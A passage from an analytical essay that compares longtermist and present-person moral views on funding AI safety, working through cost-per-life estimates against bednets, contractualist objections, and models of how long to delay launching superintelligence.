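Another group of arguments concerns planning. The author asks readers to make the best plan they can for the next trillion years, then one for the next hundred billion. The two plans will probably be identical, and the same may be true for horizons as short as a thousand or even a hundred years. In practice, planners seldom go into detail beyond 10 to 25 years, which is well within the lifetimes of most people now alive. Both a longtermist and someone who cares only about living people would then try to leave the world in good shape 25 years from now, ready for whatever comes next.

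This does show why the length of the future affects plans less than one might expect. But two people with the same deadline can have different aims. A commenter argued that longtermists would want to build whatever capacities serve longtermist goals, and that these are not the ones other people have reason to build. For example, a 25-year plan could be to dig and stock a refuge, or to come close to eliminating malaria in several countries.

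A companion to the planning argument is that people who try to do good often fail without noticing, so perhaps we should trust only work whose results we can measure quickly. That would leave very few options, which makes it more likely that both outlooks would favour the same one. If we insisted on randomised trials, the author thinks convergence would be almost certain. But the author also says that probably no work on existential risk would meet such a strict standard, so the two outlooks would agree on something like bednets instead of AI safety. A looser standard, which policy change and some technical safety research might meet, would put AI safety back on the list but make agreement less certain.

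Asked why the arguments seemed stronger to the author than to the commenter, the author added an eleventh argument, that agreement kept turning up in practice. In British policy work, people with long-term and near-term concerns had formed a coalition to make government less short-sighted. Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps start new charities, had ranked government planning for risks such as pandemics high among its near-term policy ideas. The author also knew people who worked for longtermist organisations but gave their money to neartermist ones. The coalition and the pandemic planning are evidence that good options for one outlook are often good for the other, which Lewis never denied. The last example looks more like people dividing their resources between the two outlooks than a single option being best for both, since they give their labour to one set of organisations and their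 money to another.

Of the ten arguments, the one from high risk estimates gives the most support for agreement on AI safety, and it restates the common-cause explanation. The others give reasons to expect overlap, particularly on broad aims such as better government, but little reason to expect one AI safety project to be best on both views. We also can't simply add the arguments up, because ten weak reasons make a strong case only if they aren't all weak for the same reason.

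### When agreement is evidence

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about a similar problem, which the biologist Richard Levins set out in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Every model of a natural population simplifies and is therefore partly false, so a result might come from the simplifications rather than from nature. Levins proposed building several models that simplify in different ways. If a result holds in all of them, he thought, it probably does not depend on the details of any one. He called such results robust and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." As an example, he used three different models to derive the idea that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a broad range of conditions.

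In a 1993 critique of Levins's essay, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober pointed out that robustness guarantees truth in the easy case where we know that at least one of the models is true, because anything that all of them imply must then be true as well. But if every model may be false, it is much less clear why their agreement should be evidence of truth, since they could agree because they share a mistake.

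William Wimsatt, who thought highly of robustness, had already described how this can happen. His example in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) is group selection, the idea that natural selection can favour some groups of animals over others. Biologists had built a series of mathematical models of it, which generally made it look too weak to matter. Michael Wade then found that the models shared several simplifications that biased them against group selection. For instance, they had migrants from all the groups mix in one pool before founding new groups, which removes much of the difference between groups that selection needs to act on. Because the models shared these simplifications, their agreement that group selection was weak was closer to one piece of evidence than to many.

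Jonah Schupbach offers a more exact test in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018). Suppose a result has more than one possible explanation. Getting the same result with a new method adds support if the method would probably have given a different result under one of the rival explanations. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen grains jiggling in water. One possible explanation was that the particles were alive. Watching more pollen would not have helped much to test this, but Brown went on to see the same motion in powdered glass and stone, which ruled it out because they are not alive.

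Suppose a longtermist calculates that AI safety should come first. One rival explanation is that her result depends on counting trillions of people who may never exist. A good test is to redo the calculation for living people only. If AI safety still comes first, her result doesn't depend on counting those future people.

Another explanation is that she has overestimated the danger from AI, or how much research can do about it. The second sum can't reveal this error, because it uses the same *d*. Say she is 50% confident in an estimate high enough to put AI safety first on both views. Both sums will then favour AI safety whether the estimate is right or wrong, so their agreement should leave her confidence at 50%. Now suppose other researchers estimate *d* from different evidence, by a method that would support her figure nine times out of ten if it were right and three times out of ten if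 it were wrong. If their result supports her figure, her confidence should rise to 75%.

The agreement between the moral views still helps a person whose doubts are about ethics. If she is confident about *d* and sure that one of the two views is correct, she is in the easy case that Orzack and Sober described. Whatever both views recommend is right, and she need not find out which is true. But most doubts about AI safety are not about ethics. People who reject it as a priority often do so because they think the danger is remote or the research useless, and the agreement gives them no reason to change their minds.

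A mistake about *d* also affects the two verdicts differently. If the better of the two $10 million projects in the earlier example lowers the risk by a hundredth of what its supporters think, it saves 40 living people instead of 4,000. Bednets would save 2,500, so they become the better choice on the present-person view. The longtermist figure falls from about 50 million to 500,000, which is still far more than 2,500. Both verdicts would be wrong only if the project did nothing or made an AI catastrophe more likely. An exaggerated estimate can therefore create an agreement that disappears once someone corrects it.

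## Calculating what the present-person view recommends

An exaggerated estimate can make two moral views agree when they shouldn't, so it is worth calculating what the present-person view recommends without counting future generations. One way is to work out how much a safety project would have to lower the risk of catastrophe to do as much good for living people as the best alternative use of the same money. This break-even risk reduction depends on how many people a catastrophe would kill and how much it costs to save a life by other means, but not on how dangerous AI is. The danger matters later, in judging whether a real project could achieve the reduction.

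### What a billion dollars has to achieve

The usual alternative is malaria prevention. GiveWell looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. According to its *Our Top Charities*, a bednet costs about $6, and the nets GiveWell funded through the Against Malaria Foundation in 2022–2024 saved one life per $5,500 on average.

At that price $1 billion saves about 182,000 people. Extinction would kill eight billion, so a safety project that costs $1 billion breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by

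$1 billion ÷ ($5,500 × 8 billion) ≈ 0.000023

That is 0.0023 percentage points, or one chance in 44,000. If the catastrophe would kill five billion people instead of everyone, the project has to lower its probability by 0.0036 points. If everyone would die but saving a life costs $4,500, a common figure a few years ago, the required reduction is 0.0028 points.

A whole billion dollars might not save lives at $5,500 each. In its nineteen years, GiveWell has directed a little over $1 billion to malaria prevention, which it expects to save more than 235,000 people. In 2025 it sent only about $124 million to its four top charities. In 2026 Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, raised its yearly allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving expects the increase to bring the least effective grants GiveWell still makes roughly level with Coefficient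 Giving's own minimum standard. The cost of saving a life should therefore rise as the money is spent. If it doubled to $11,000, the safety project would have to achieve only half as much.

Whether a reduction of 0.0023 points is large depends on how much risk there is to remove. Shulman and Thornley collect several estimates. Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10% over a century. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith puts it above 10% by 2070, and the median machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey gave 5% for extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that researchers' answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording. The table includes lower figures for this reason and because some of these outcomes would leave many people alive.

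| Chance that AI kills everyone | Share of that risk $1 billion must remove to match bednets |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.023% (one part in 4,400) |
| 5% | 0.045% (one part in 2,200) |
| 1% | 0.23% (one part in 440) |
| 0.1% | 2.3% (one part in 44) |

### Lewis's estimate

Two years after his warning about suspicious convergence, Lewis did the present-person calculation himself in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018). He started with 7.6 billion people with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, which leaves an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, or one in 10,000 each year, and a project that costs $1 billion a year and removes a hundredth of that year's risk. He estimated that each year of life saved would cost $9,200 on average, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000.

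Dividing the project's cost by the expected number of years saved gives a figure below $9,200. A hundredth of one in 10,000 is one in a million, and a millionth of 247 billion years is 247,000 years, so each year costs about $4,000. Lewis gives 330,000 years, or about $3,000 each, because he entered ranges instead of single numbers. The $9,200 is an average of many possible costs per year, so cases in which the project achieves very little pull it up. Suppose that $1,000 is equally likely to save one year or nine. The two costs per year are $1,000 and $111, which average about $556, but a donor who makes many such gifts will save an average of five years per gift and so pay about $200 a year. For someone who wants to save as many years as possible, $3,000 is the better reading of Lewis's assumptions.

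One commenter on Lewis's post calculated a cost of about $40 per year of life saved, having read the project's cost as $1 billion for the whole century. The commenter withdrew the figure after Lewis explained that the project costs $1 billion every year. Another commenter had estimated that AI safety work could save a living person for $125. Lewis's point estimates imply about $130,000 a person, roughly a thousand times as much. Almost all of that gap comes from two assumptions about risk and cost, so this commenter and Lewis could hold exactly the same moral view. The commenter put the risk at 10%, while Lewis put it at 1%. The commenter also assumed that a single payment of $1 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk, whereas Lewis has the donor pay that amount every year for a hundred years.

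Lewis concluded that reducing extinction risk is a good buy for people alive today, better than extra healthcare spending in rich countries, but probably not the best. He added in brackets that "we should be suspicious if it were". The best global health programmes are far cheaper. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, takes about $100 per year of life as their price, so on Lewis's inputs safety work costs 30 to 40 times too much. (With $100 a year as the benchmark, the break-even for $1 billion rises from 0.0023 to about 0.0038 points, because bednets mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person.)

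He allowed that someone who thought the risk unusually high, or the work unusually easy, might reasonably rank it first. In his model, a small change in assumptions is enough. If the risk is 10% over the next 30 years and the other inputs stay the same, saving a year of life costs about $120.

Counting years also raises the question of why death is bad. Lewis assumes that people who die lose whatever life they would otherwise have had. A commenter replied that many defenders of person-affecting views follow the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who thinks the badness of death also depends on how closely a person is psychologically connected to her future self. On this view, a baby loses less by dying than a twenty-year-old does. This makes extinction less bad, but it reduces the value of bednets even more. Others agree with Epicurus that death does not harm the person who dies. They would see little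 reason to prevent a painless extinction for the sake of the living, and little reason to buy bednets except to prevent the suffering of the sick and the grief of parents.

### What a government would pay

The package that Shulman and Thornley recommend to the US government has an easier test to meet, because it only has to be worth its cost. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They think it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe that kills at least five billion people in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

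With fewer than nine billion people in the world, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine. So the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which would save 181,500 lives on average in a population of 330 million. Shulman and Thornley use the Department of Transportation's lowest value for a life, $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting the benefit by 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion. About 80% of the years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so their share is $517 billion, still well above the cost.

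These inputs are deliberately cautious. Their best guess is that the package would lower the risk by 0.5 points. With that figure, a more usual $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is over 20 times the cost. A less generous test is to value each year of healthy life at $100,000 and keep the cautious 0.1 points and 7% rate. The benefit is then about $412 billion, of which the share for people alive today would be about $330 billion, less than the $400 billion cost.

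Of the $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, about $300 billion is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. They can defend the pandemic spending without forecasting an unprecedented disaster, because pandemics like COVID-19 happen about once a century and that one cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. There is no similar record of AI disasters to support the AI spending.

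The AI component does need only a small reduction in risk to justify its cost. If a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, spending $10 billion breaks even at about 0.0015 points, or 0.0019 counting only Americans alive today. To save as many lives per dollar as bednets do at $5,500 a life, the same $10 billion would have to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by 0.036 points, about twenty times as much.

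The package as a whole probably fails that second test. If it cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it saves five million people worldwide on average, at $80,000 each. On the best guess of 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000 each, which is still about three times the cost of saving a life with bednets. So anyone who cites Shulman and Thornley to show that AI safety comes first for people alive today is claiming much more than they did.

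### Lifland's estimate and falling returns

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who works on AI risk, found AI safety in first place when he compared several causes in 2022 and counted only current lives. He was suspicious of the idea that the same work should come first whether or not one cares about future people, and set out to test it. These were his rough prices for saving one person, or doing an equivalent amount of good:

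- AI safety, $375
- animal welfare, $450
- prevention of extinction by pandemics, $1,000
- prevention of nuclear war, $1,250
- global health, $4,500

For AI, he started with a guess 80,000 Hours had published several years earlier, that spending another $100 million a year would lower the risk by 1%. He interpreted this as a hundredth of the existing risk, which he took from Ord to be 10%, and assumed the spending would have to last 30 years. On these assumptions, $3 billion would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points and save eight million living people on average.

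In this calculation, AI safety is twelve times as cost-effective as global health. Lifland still called the causes about equally cost-effective, because any of the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred. He concluded that strongly preferring work on existential risk may require caring about future people.

Commenters gave reasons to lower the estimate of AI safety's cost-effectiveness. Ord's 10% is spread over a whole century. If the average person has 32.5 years left, as Lewis assumed, about a third of today's people would still be alive if a catastrophe struck at a random moment in the next hundred years. The price then rises from $375 to about $1,150. The correction is much smaller for anyone who expects the danger within twenty years. Animal welfare does far worse on the present-person view, even if the view is extended to animals. Farmed chickens live between 40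 days and two years, and reforms usually help later flocks, so the money would help hardly any animals alive when it was donated.

A more damaging objection is that returns fall as spending grows. A commenter who had covered the subject in 80,000 Hours' newsletter noted that less than $300 million a year was then going to the top priorities in existential risk. The commenter thought people would probably spend tens of billions over the next few decades, maybe hundreds, and that further donations might then achieve 10 to 100 times less per dollar than the first billion did. A tenfold fall in returns would raise Lifland's $375 to $3,750, which still narrowly beats bednets at $5,500, but a hundredfold fall would raise it to $37,500, making bednets much the better option. Bednets overtake AI safety once returns fall about fifteenfold.

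The commenter's best guess was that returns are logarithmic, so every tenfold increase in total spending reduces risk by the same amount, and the next dollar reduces risk a tenth as much at $10 billion as at $1 billion. Suppose each tenfold increase lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Saving one more living person then costs about $290 when total spending is $1 billion, $2,900 at $10 billion, and the same as saving a life with bednets at about $19 billion. Someone who holds the present-person view should stop adding money there. If each tenfold increase lowers the risk by a full percentage point, she should continue to about $190 billion.

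Alexander's example in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* depends on the same uncertainty. His price of $30 million for a one-in-a-million cut in risk is another break-even calculation, equivalent to 0.0033 percentage points per $1 billion. Alexander supposed that the money could achieve much more than that, which Lifland thought was far from obvious. At the break-even rate, a cut of 0.01 points would cost $3 billion. A proposed fund for existential risk was aiming to pay between $100 million and $1 billion for the same cut. The break-even price is only three times the top of that range, a difference well within the error of such estimates. Another commenter pointed out that the fund's range was a target and didn't show that anyone could reduce risk at that price, just as an announcement by GiveWell that it would pay $500 to save a life would not show that anyone could save one for that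 amount.

### The input that decides the order

The table gives the estimates in the same units so they are easier to compare. The rows for Shulman and Thornley cover their whole package and are based on five billion deaths, while the other rows are based on a catastrophe that kills everyone.

| Source of the estimate | Cut in risk per $1 billion, in percentage points | Cost per living person saved |
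|---|---|---|
| Lewis, single-number inputs | 0.0001 | $130,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | 0.00025 | $80,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, best guess | 0.00125 | $16,000 |
| Break-even with bednets | 0.0023 | $5,500 |
| Lifland, AI only | 0.033 | $375 |
| Commenter on Lewis, AI only | 0.1 | $125 |

Estimates of how much AI risk the next $1 billion would remove differ by a factor of a thousand, and the break-even point is near the middle of them, so this input decides the order. No other input matters nearly as much. Replacing $4,500 a life with $5,500 moves the break-even by about a fifth, and the expert estimates of AI risk quoted earlier differ by a factor of about two. Every estimate of how much risk the money would remove is somebody's judgement. Lewis borrowed his from a paper on biosecurity, and Lifland's goes back to the old guess by 80,000 Hours.

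Someone who maximises expected lives saved can favour AI safety without believing the optimistic figures. If $1 billion has a 3% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 points and otherwise does nothing, it lowers the risk by 0.003 points on average, which is enough to beat bednets. This is a serious argument for AI safety on the present-person view, and people with modest hopes for the research may fund it for this reason. But safety work could also backfire, such as by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner. A 3% chance of raising the risk by 0.1 points would cancel the gain exactly. Lifland himself was unsure whether earlier work, apart from building up the field, had done more good than harm.

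### If small chances do not add up

Every calculation so far treats giving each of eight billion people a 1-in-44,000 chance of being saved as equal to saving 182,000 people for certain. Some moral theories reject that equivalence, and a person who cares only about people alive now can hold one of them.

The best known is contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in 1998. It holds that an act is wrong if other people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each person can object only on her own behalf, so people's complaints can't be added together. In Scanlon's example, a technician in a television station is getting painful electric shocks, and the only way to free him is to interrupt the broadcast of the World Cup final for ten minutes. Millions of viewers would be annoyed, but none has a complaint nearly as strong as his, so the station should cut the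 broadcast.

Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* (Against Malaria Foundation) extends this to risks. Suppose that Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people have a 1% chance each, and you can remove either her risk or all of theirs. On average, helping the 200 saves two lives and helping Amy saves half a life. Under ex ante contractualism, which is based on each person's prospects beforehand, you should probably still help Amy, because no one else's claim comes close to hers.

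Another version, called ex post, looks at the harms that will actually happen to someone, whoever it turns out to be. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, shows why even this version gives little support to work on catastrophes. She imagines 100 million people who each have a 0.005% risk of a fatal disease, and one man, Arthur, who already has it. We can either give the 100 million a cheap pill that would protect them or give Arthur an expensive treatment that would almost certainly cure him. If the risks are independent, about 5,000 people will die without the pill, and an ex post contractualist can act for their sake. But if the risks are linked, so that either everyone falls ill or nobody does, there is no outcome in which 5,000 people die. Each of the 100 million possible complaints is then discounted by 99.995%, so Arthur's is stronger than any of them. An AI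 catastrophe has this all-or-nothing form, as do asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions.

Curran is writing about future people, but the reasoning applies equally to the living. Bednets also offer each person only a small chance of benefiting. At $6 a net and $5,500 a life, one net has about one chance in 900 of saving somebody. For $1 billion of safety work to do as much for each person on Earth, it would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.11 percentage points, nearly fifty times the ordinary break-even. If two people share each net, the required reduction is half as large. The commenter who arrived at $125 a life assumed a reduction of almost exactly 0.1 points. So a contractualist who is optimistic about safety research can prefer it to bednets, but one who accepts Lifland's figure probably can't.

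Rethink Priorities concedes that AI safety "clearly beats global poverty work even given contractualism" if the risk from AI is high enough and soon enough, and donors can reduce it by enough. But it doubts that most people believe these conditions are met.

Contractualism also has a problem. Applied strictly, ex ante contractualism would have a donor cure one patient who is certain to die rather than hand out 167 million nets that would save about 180,000 people, because nobody who receives a net has a claim as strong as the patient's. Contractualists can soften this by letting numbers count when the competing claims are close in strength, but that doesn't help here, because a one in 900 chance of being saved by a net is a much weaker claim than the patient's.

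Curran considers a similar case. A volcano has a 0.05% chance of destroying a city of ten million, and the money that would make the city safe could instead cure a man called Donald. Most people think a government should protect the city, but contractualism seems to favour curing Donald. Her first reply is that a government runs many such schemes, and a large enough programme is almost sure to save lives somewhere. But she thinks this does little to justify a programme with only a 70% chance of saving anyone, and that it lets useless projects be justified by grouping them with good ones.

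Her second reply is more relevant to AI. Earthquake-resistant buildings reliably save lives when an earthquake comes, and the chance of benefit in any one year is small only because earthquakes are rare. With attempts to influence the far future, the chance is small because we don't know whether they work at all, and waiting longer doesn't improve it. Safety research could be like either. A contractualist would favor it more if she thought the methods would work and only the danger was uncertain. But a catastrophe that can happen only once gives her no repeated occurrences over which to expect the benefits.

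### The longtermist side of the sum

Longtermists usually think the comparison with bednets is too easy to be worth making. If we apply the multiplier of 12,500 from Newberry's smallest scenario, even Lewis's figure of $130,000 a life falls to about $10. Thorstad argues that such multipliers are far too large because they assume that humanity will live out its full span once it has survived the present danger.

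Suppose that the risk of extinction is 20% in this century and in every later one. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect to last only about four more. At ten billion lives per century, that is about 40 billion future lives instead of 100 trillion, and the multiplier drops from 12,500 to 6. On Lewis's inputs, safety work would then cost about $22,000 per life saved on the longtermist view. Bednets save a life for less, so both views would favor bednets over safety work.

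The effect on published estimates is large. Thorstad reworks a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie about spending $250 billion on biosecurity. One of their three models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life. If the spending reduces only this century's risk, and the background risk is 20% a century, the cost is between $35,000 and $100,000. With a background risk of 1%, it is $1,800 to $5,000, still well above the $100 benchmark.

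His formula has an odd consequence. If *r* is the total risk per century and *b* is the part that a project addresses, removing a hundredth of *b* in this century adds

10<sup>12</sup> × 0.01*b* ÷ *r*

years of life, where 10<sup>12</sup> is the number of years that ten billion people live in a century. If the project addresses the whole risk, *b* equals *r* and the two cancel. It is then worth the same whether the risk is 1% or 20%, because a more dangerous world has more risk to remove but a shorter future to save. And if AI is only one danger among several, raising the others makes work on AI less valuable. On the present-person view, by contrast, removing a hundredth of a 20% risk saves twenty times as many people as removing a hundredth of a 1% risk. So a frightening estimate of AI risk helps the case for living people more than the case for future ones. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025)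 reports a related result from economics, that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to invest in avoiding it.

Longtermists answer that the risk may be high now but soon fall permanently to a very low level, which Thorstad calls the Time of Perils hypothesis. If it falls to 0.1% a century, the future holds about ten trillion lives and the multiplier is back above a thousand. Many people who work on AI safety believe something like this because they expect well-designed AI to protect humanity from other dangers. But it is an extra assumption about the world, which Thorstad doubts and the present-person case doesn't need.

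He also questions how many people there will be. Longtermists often assume a steady population of ten billion on Earth, but fertility is below replacement in most rich countries and falling elsewhere. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if current trends continue, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. That would bring the multiplier below 5 even with no background risk. Large populations of digital minds would undo this result, and fertility trends could reverse over so long a period.

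Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, challenge the idea that extinction is a special case. Longtermists usually assume that humanity would eventually recover from any lesser disaster. Alexandrie and Eden divide the share of all present and future lives lost in a disaster by the share of present lives lost. For extinction, both shares are 100%, so the ratio is 1. If a disaster killed half of humanity and the population later recovered, the ratio would be well below 1, and preventing the disaster would matter less to a longtermist.

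Whether the population would recover depends on why people have children. If natural resources limit the population, as Thomas Malthus thought, survivors have more land each and raise larger families until the population recovers. If families mostly follow social norms about size, half as many people will have half as many children, and the loss is permanent. A third model, by the economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro, includes the effect of higher wages, which mean that survivors give up more income when they take time off for children. With standard inputs, this model predicts that any non-extinction disaster that kills more than about 13% of people leads to an even larger percentage loss of population in the long run. Alexandrie adds that none of the three models predicts a recovery when a disaster destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion.

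The same logic applies to saving lives. Alexandrie and Eden propose buying bednets and giving the region $40,000 of capital for each person saved, so that wages and wealth per head stay the same. This is expensive, at $45,000 a life, but in the Becker and Barro model it makes the population permanently larger. If the future holds 10<sup>24</sup> lives, $100 spent this way adds about 275 billion, over a thousand times what Greaves and MacAskill estimate for biosecurity. Alexandrie and Eden don't claim this figure is accurate, since it requires the model to hold indefinitely, and they mention cloning and mind uploading among the things that could make it fail.

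Even so, the model raises the risk reduction a longtermist should require from AI safety spending. If saving a given share of today's people increases every later generation by the same share, $1 billion spent on nets and capital does as much for the future as lowering the risk of extinction by about 0.0003 points. This longtermist break-even is roughly an eighth of the present-person one, whereas the simple multiplier suggests one part in 12,500. If family size depends only on social norms, only the nets have a lasting effect, and the break-even is 0.0023 points on both views. The supporters of poverty charities whom Lewis criticised could have made a similar argument.

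## Testing choices on which the views should differ

These inputs are so uncertain that anyone who wants the two views to agree can usually find figures that make them agree. One way around this is to look for a choice on which the views should disagree, work out what each implies, and see whether the people who claim agreement accept the difference or come up with a new reason for the answer they already had.

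To apply this test to Oliver, suppose his opera company can either stage a difficult new work for two hundred connoisseurs or tour hospitals with a shortened *Carmen*. The new work is probably better for the arts, and the tour for human welfare. If Oliver agrees, he may still be wrong that the opera is best for both aims, but he is at least judging the two aims separately. If he argues that difficult new works are also what hospital patients really need, Eleanor has reason to doubt that he is judging them separately.

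A new reason may still be a good one, but it deserves more trust if the person who gives it also applies it where it weakens her case. For instance, someone who defends a pause by saying that advanced AI would do little for medicine should stop citing cures as a benefit of getting AI right.

The test needs a choice in which saving people alive now conflicts with securing humanity's survival later. An ordinary grant for safety research doesn't qualify, because lowering the near-term risk of extinction helps both the living and their descendants. The choice of when to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, does qualify if such AI could also cure the diseases that will otherwise kill most people alive today.

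### Launching now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out when people alive today should want superintelligence if only their own interests count. His earlier philosophical work on the far future helped to found longtermism. He rejects the comparison some writers make between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a roulette player can avoid the danger by not playing, while about 170,000 people already die every day. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

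His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 more years. With it, he supposes, rejuvenation treatments would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy as long as

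(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. At a 90% risk, for example, the average person could expect 140 more years instead of 40, although nine times out of ten everybody would be dead.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The result also depends on valuing distant years as much as the next few. With a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years count as about 33 and 40 years as about 18, so the limit falls to roughly 44%.

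Bostrom does not recommend launching at a 97% risk. When a commenter read him that way, he replied that the model only identifies when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that it leaves out much, including how people value very long lives. The model also leaves out the option of waiting.

### What a year of delay costs

The two views differ over how long to wait while researchers make superintelligence safer, so a choice between launching it now and never launching it doesn't separate them very well. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) considers a planner who cares only whether humanity reaches a long and good future. If other dangers carry some minimum risk of extinction every year, humanity will eventually die out without superintelligence, so this planner should also launch it at some point, however dangerous it is.

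Suppose a launch today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone. This is Ord's figure for the risk of existential catastrophe if human-level AI arrives within a century. If the world waits a year, one person in 40 dies before the launch and loses an 80% chance of 1,400 more years. That is an average loss of 28 years per person across the whole population. But everyone also gets about a year of ordinary life before the launch, so the net loss is 27 years. Each percentage point off the risk adds an average of 14 years per person, so waiting is better only if the risk falls by more than about 1.9 points in that year.

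More generally, let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful one, and *p* the current risk of catastrophe. A planner who counts only living people should wait while the risk falls each year by more than

*m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*) − *m*<sub>1</sub>

With *m*<sub>0</sub> at 1/40, *m*<sub>1</sub> at 1/1,400 and *p* at 20%, this comes to 1.9 points.

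Binder's planner disregards deaths from old age during the wait, so the only reason to launch sooner is that something else might destroy humanity first. If the background risk of extinction is *b* a year, this planner waits as long as the risk from AI is falling by more than *b*(1 − *p*) a year. With Binder's illustrative figure of 0.1% a year for *b*, the threshold is 0.08 percentage points. If research lowers the risk by one percentage point a year, Binder's planner therefore keeps waiting, while a planner who counts only the living launches now.

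*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a similar rule for a single AI company. A month's pause is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from later development by more than the risk the company's existing systems pose during that month. Growing computing power complicates this comparison, because a company that pauses has more computing power when it resumes and may develop AI differently than it would have without the pause.

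The table shows the best delay if each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The figures for a life expectancy of 1,400 years come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last two columns use the same method for a life expectancy of 60 years and for Binder's planner.

| Risk if launched today | Living people, 1,400 years | Living people, 1,400 years, 3% discount | Living people, 60 years | Long future only |
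|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 11 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 20 years | 38 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 24 years | 42 years |

At a starting risk of 20%, someone planning for people now alive, without discounting, would launch after eight months, when the risk was still nearly 19%. Binder's planner would wait 29 years, until the risk was below 1%. By then about half of those people would have died of other causes.

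Discounting lengthens the best delay for people alive today because it reduces the value of a successful launch. But if life afterwards would be much better as well as longer, someone who discounts the future also wants that life to start sooner. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, the best delay Bostrom calculates at a 20% risk falls from 2.6 years to zero. Adding a typical reluctance to gamble with years of life raises it to about 13 months.

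### Where the gap narrows

If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, living people lose much less by waiting. The threshold at a 20% risk falls from 1.9 points a year to 0.3, and the best delay rises to about 11 years. Ordinary medicine could have a similar effect. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years without superintelligence. No more of them would then die during a 50-year wait than would die now in a wait of under ten years. One commenter fairly objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though it would greatly change his answer.

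Binder's planner is patient because the assumed background risk is so low. If other dangers had a 1% chance of causing extinction each year, the planner's threshold would be 0.8 points instead of 0.08. A longtermist who thinks the world is very dangerous even without superintelligence therefore has much less reason to wait.

The gap also narrows when safety research is going very well. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after a company has a system it could launch, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. He supposes that progress is very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slower after that. On these assumptions, the best plan for people alive today is often to pause for some months or a few years once the system is ready to launch. It can also be best to hurry to reach that stage, and Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift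 to harbor, slow to berth". If the starting risk were 20% and research removed 90% of the remaining risk each year, someone planning for people alive today would wait 1.3 years and Binder's planner would wait 2.7, so they would disagree only about how long to pause.

People who think the danger is extreme can support a much longer pause on either view. Bostrom calculates that the best delay for living people is 76 years if the risk is 80%, research removes only 1% of it a year, and the discount rate is 3%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, think disaster is almost certain, so they don't need to appeal to future generations. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and still wants to wait for decades probably does need to make that appeal.

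Living people also have different interests. On the same formula, a person with ten years left should wait another year only if the risk would fall by about 8 points, while a person with 60 years left needs a fall of only 1.3. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst-off would bring the best date forward, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Someone who thinks seventy years is a full life and further years add little would choose a later date. Bostrom thinks this view comes from the miseries of old age as we know it, which successful rejuvenation would remove.

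### Consent and the wish for humanity to go on

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the case for rushing ahead abhorrent in present circumstances. His first complaint is that Bostrom mostly counts people's well-being instead of what they want. Häggström expects that most ordinary people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, but he has no survey to support this. Bostrom does use published research on how people value extra years of life, but people's reluctance to gamble with their own lifespans may be a poor guide to how they feel about risking everyone's lives.

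Häggström's second complaint is that a launch would put eight billion people at risk whether or not they had consented, whereas a heart patient chooses whether to have the operation. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In reply to a similar objection, Bostrom said that one can set out the harms and benefits of a decision without settling who should make it. That seems right, but if so, the arithmetic alone can't justify a launch.

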